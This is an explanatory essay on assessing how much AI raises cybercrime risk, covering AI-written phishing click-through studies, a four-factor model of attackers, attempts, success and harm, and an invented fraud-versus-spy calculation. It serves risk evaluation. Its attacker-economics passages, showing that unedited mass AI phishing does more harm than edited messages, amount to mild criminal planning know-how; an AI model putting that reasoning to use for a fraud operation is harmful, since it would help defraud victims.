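The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* makes that change when it continues "than human ones", while the article keeps Microsoft's phrase, "standard attempts". The headline isn't strictly false, since a person probably wrote the original spam, but it compares the AI with the weakest human work in the experiment. A short summary of Microsoft's report repeats the comparison and lists it under "Speed", although a click-through rate measures how many people clicked, not how fast the attacker worked.

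The experts reached 54% without using AI, so the gap between 12% and 54% mainly shows that a carefully written, relevant email works better than spam. It isn't evidence that AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. The AI's clear advantage over the experts was in saving labour, since researching and writing an email by hand took them about 34 minutes per target.

The field experiment at TU Braunschweig shows even more clearly how much the baseline matters. The table gives the click-through rate of the AI-written, personalised emails as a multiple of the rate for each alternative.

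| Baseline | 2024 experiment | TU Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| Generic emails | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Emails by a skilled person | 1.0 times | 0.4 times |

(The 1.8 covers only employees with public information online, so that the groups are comparable.)

Both baselines are legitimate, but they describe different attackers. A criminal who would otherwise send spam gains a lot of clicks from the AI. A skilled fraudster gains no clicks, and at TU Braunschweig would have lost more than half of them, but could reach many more people in the same time. Uplift compares an attacker's results with AI to those from the best means otherwise available, so an assessor has to say which attacker they mean.

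The date of the baseline matters too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares attackers who use AI with attackers who have none or get almost no benefit from it. Its baseline comes mostly from data from before criminals widely adopted AI. This suits a government that wants to know how much AI has added to cybercrime in total. A developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to compare it with the models criminals can already use. Otherwise the developer would attribute uplift from existing models to the new one.

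### Models that multiply attackers, attempts, success and harm

A click-through rate covers only one part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the organisation SaferAI, estimates the expected damage per year from each kind of attack by multiplying four numbers:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

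The researchers applied this to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They then estimated how each number would change as AI improved on two sets of hacking tasks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on small businesses. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

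With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. None of the four numbers was consistently the main cause of the increases.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Automation could still mainly add volume, because the model treats new attackers as a separate factor. When the researchers combined attackers and attempts, amateur phishing and one kind of data theft had the largest increases in volume. These results also reflect the judgments of simulated experts rather than observed attacks. The experts assumed that law enforcement and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often each criminal could attack.

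The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. Neither set of tasks measured social engineering, so even the phishing estimates depend on how well AI solves hacking problems. The four numbers don't distinguish an AI working alone from an AI working with a person. To compare the two, an assessor would have to estimate each number twice.

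The approach can still be used to estimate how much harm would follow if a model reached a capability threshold, and how much of that harm safeguards would prevent. A capability test can't measure either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, presents the approach as a way to fill these gaps left by AI companies' capability thresholds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula and subtracts the harm expected without AI. In the general version of the formula, AI can change the number of attacks, their chance of success or the harm from each success. The main version holds the harm per success fixed. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same mass email, but it would leave out the added harm when a person picks richer victims or gets more money out of each one.

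### An invented example, and its reverse

The following numbers are invented. A fraud gang has 100 hours of staff time a month. If staff edit every AI-written message, each takes five minutes. Without editing, each takes one minute of general supervision. Editing raises the share of messages that end in a payment from 1% to 1.05%, a relative improvement of 5%. The average payment is $500.

A spy wants access to one organisation, and a successful break-in would do $10 million of damage. The spy gets only one attempt, because a failure would put the organisation on alert. Human editing again raises the chance of success by 5%, from 10% to 10.5%.

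| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, edited | 1,200 | 1.05% | $500 | $6,300 |
| Fraud, unedited | 6,000 | 1% | $500 | $30,000 |
| Spy, edited | 1 | 10.5% | $10 million | $1,050,000 |
| Spy, unedited | 1 | 10% | $10 million | $1,000,000 |

The gang does almost five times as much harm if it stops editing. To make up for the lost volume, editing would have to raise the success rate from 1% to 5%. SaferAI's researchers divide a change in risk among its causes by taking the logarithm of the change in each number. By that method, the number of attempts accounts for about 97% of the difference between the two fraud campaigns.

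The gang's advantage depends on having enough targets and on the extra messages not alerting banks or email filters. But the unedited campaign would still do more harm than the edited one unless its success rate fell from 1% to 0.21% or lower.

For the spy, automation adds no attempts, so only the edit changes the result. It raises the expected harm by $50,000, more than the gang's monthly total without editing. A person who did more than edit, for example by choosing a better way in, could add much more.

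Real cyber harm may be similarly lopsided. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on earlier reports, says that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. It also argues that the risk often comes from a fairly small number of highly capable attackers. If so, people could add almost nothing on average across all attacks but still make a large difference to the few that do the most damage. An assessor should therefore report results for mass attacks and attacks on high-value targets separately.

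### When does a person make a meaningful difference?

A practical test is to imagine the same attack without the person and ask four questions:

- Does its chance of success change?
- Does the cost per target change?
- Does it require more or less skill?
- Does the number of people who could carry it out change?

Human involvement makes a meaningful difference if any of the answers changes by more than a margin the assessor chose in advance. The assessor should also report the direction of the change. In the invented fraud, removing the editor barely changes the chance of success but cuts the labour per target by four fifths. The editor matters there because their labour limits the attack's scale. An assessor who looked only at success rates would treat the edited and unedited campaigns as equally dangerous.

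The formula helps an assessor choose the margin, because a 5% change in any one of its numbers changes the expected harm by 5%. An assessor who ignores changes of less than 10% could disregard the editor's effect on success, but not a fivefold change in attempts. For a single valuable target, a margin in dollars or lives makes more sense, because 5% of a disaster can still be a large loss. If the experiment is too small to show which side of the margin the true effect falls on, the assessor should report the result as unknown rather than as no difference.

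Skill is harder to judge than success or cost, because an attack can need a person without needing an expert. An assessor can test whether expertise matters by giving experts and novices the same AI and the same task. If the novices do as well as the experts, the attack still needs a person, but that person doesn't need expertise.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this design. Novices using language models beat experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that included experts. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have favoured the novices, and no experts used the models. The result still suggests that AI can remove the need for expertise even when a person remains involved. The phishing and penetration-testing trials can't show whether this happened, because experts edited the emails and the people guiding the agent all had relevant experience.

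The number of possible attackers depends on cost as well as skill. If an attack needs no expertise but takes $100,000 of computing, few new criminals will be able to afford it, but many could try it if it cost $20. Some still wouldn't, because they fear prison or have no way to collect the money, so the assessor should estimate how many people would attack, not just how many could.

### What should an evaluation record?

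An assessor should report who did the human work, what they knew and whether they had helped to build the system. In the 2024 phishing experiment, the editors had built the tool, and an outsider might have made more changes. The assessor should also report the hours spent building the system separately from those spent on each target, because an attacker has to build the system only once.

An assessor should log the editing time for each message, including messages the editor checked and left unchanged. A published log would help explain why Heiding and colleagues give two different averages.

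To measure how much the editor changed, researchers should keep every draft and every edited version. They could also have the editor go through all the drafts first, then randomly assign each volunteer the original or the edited version. They could then compare the two versions of only the emails the editor changed. If the editor changes about half the drafts, as in the 2024 experiment, this design needs roughly half as many volunteers to detect the same effect. People who don't know which version they are reading should grade the changes.

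Yu and colleagues offer a good model for network intrusions. Two experts independently labelled each human intervention by the task under way, the kind of help given and what the agent did next, and a third reviewed any disagreements. The researchers also noted whether the person had stepped in unprompted or was answering the agent's question. An assessor of criminal risk should also record whether a fixed automatic reply would have worked just as well, because if so, the attack doesn't really depend on the person.

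The most important gap in the phishing research is what happens after someone clicks a phishing link. Heiding and colleagues list this as future work, including how often a click leads to a successful attack. For example, a stolen password is often not enough to get into an account. Microsoft reports that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, blocks more than 99% of unauthorised attempts to access accounts.

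An assessor who counts attempts can also miss the attacks that matter most. Business email compromise made up only 2% of the threats Microsoft observed but 21% of attack outcomes, more than ransomware. The two percentages have different denominators, but they show why an assessor shouldn't judge harm by the number of malicious messages.

Researchers can't take volunteers' money to see how a scam would end, but they can record whether people reply, whether they report the message, and how long it takes someone to warn the others. They can also measure how much time a person on the attacker's side would need for each conversation.

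When scoring intrusion tests, Yu and colleagues gave no extra points for copying more data with access that a tester already had. This suits a network's owner, who wants a list of weaknesses to fix. But a victim's losses can depend heavily on how much data the attacker takes, so an assessment of harm should record the amount too.

Finally, the report should give the model's version, the number of runs and how the assessor counted refusals. On one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal by a model working alone as zero. This is right for measuring a model with its safeguards, but it can understate what an attacker could get from an equally capable model without safeguards.

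The AI model's version matters because results go out of date quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* bases its "state of the art" level partly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. The paper's final simulations ran in October 2025, so its estimates of current risk describe AI that is now more than a year old.
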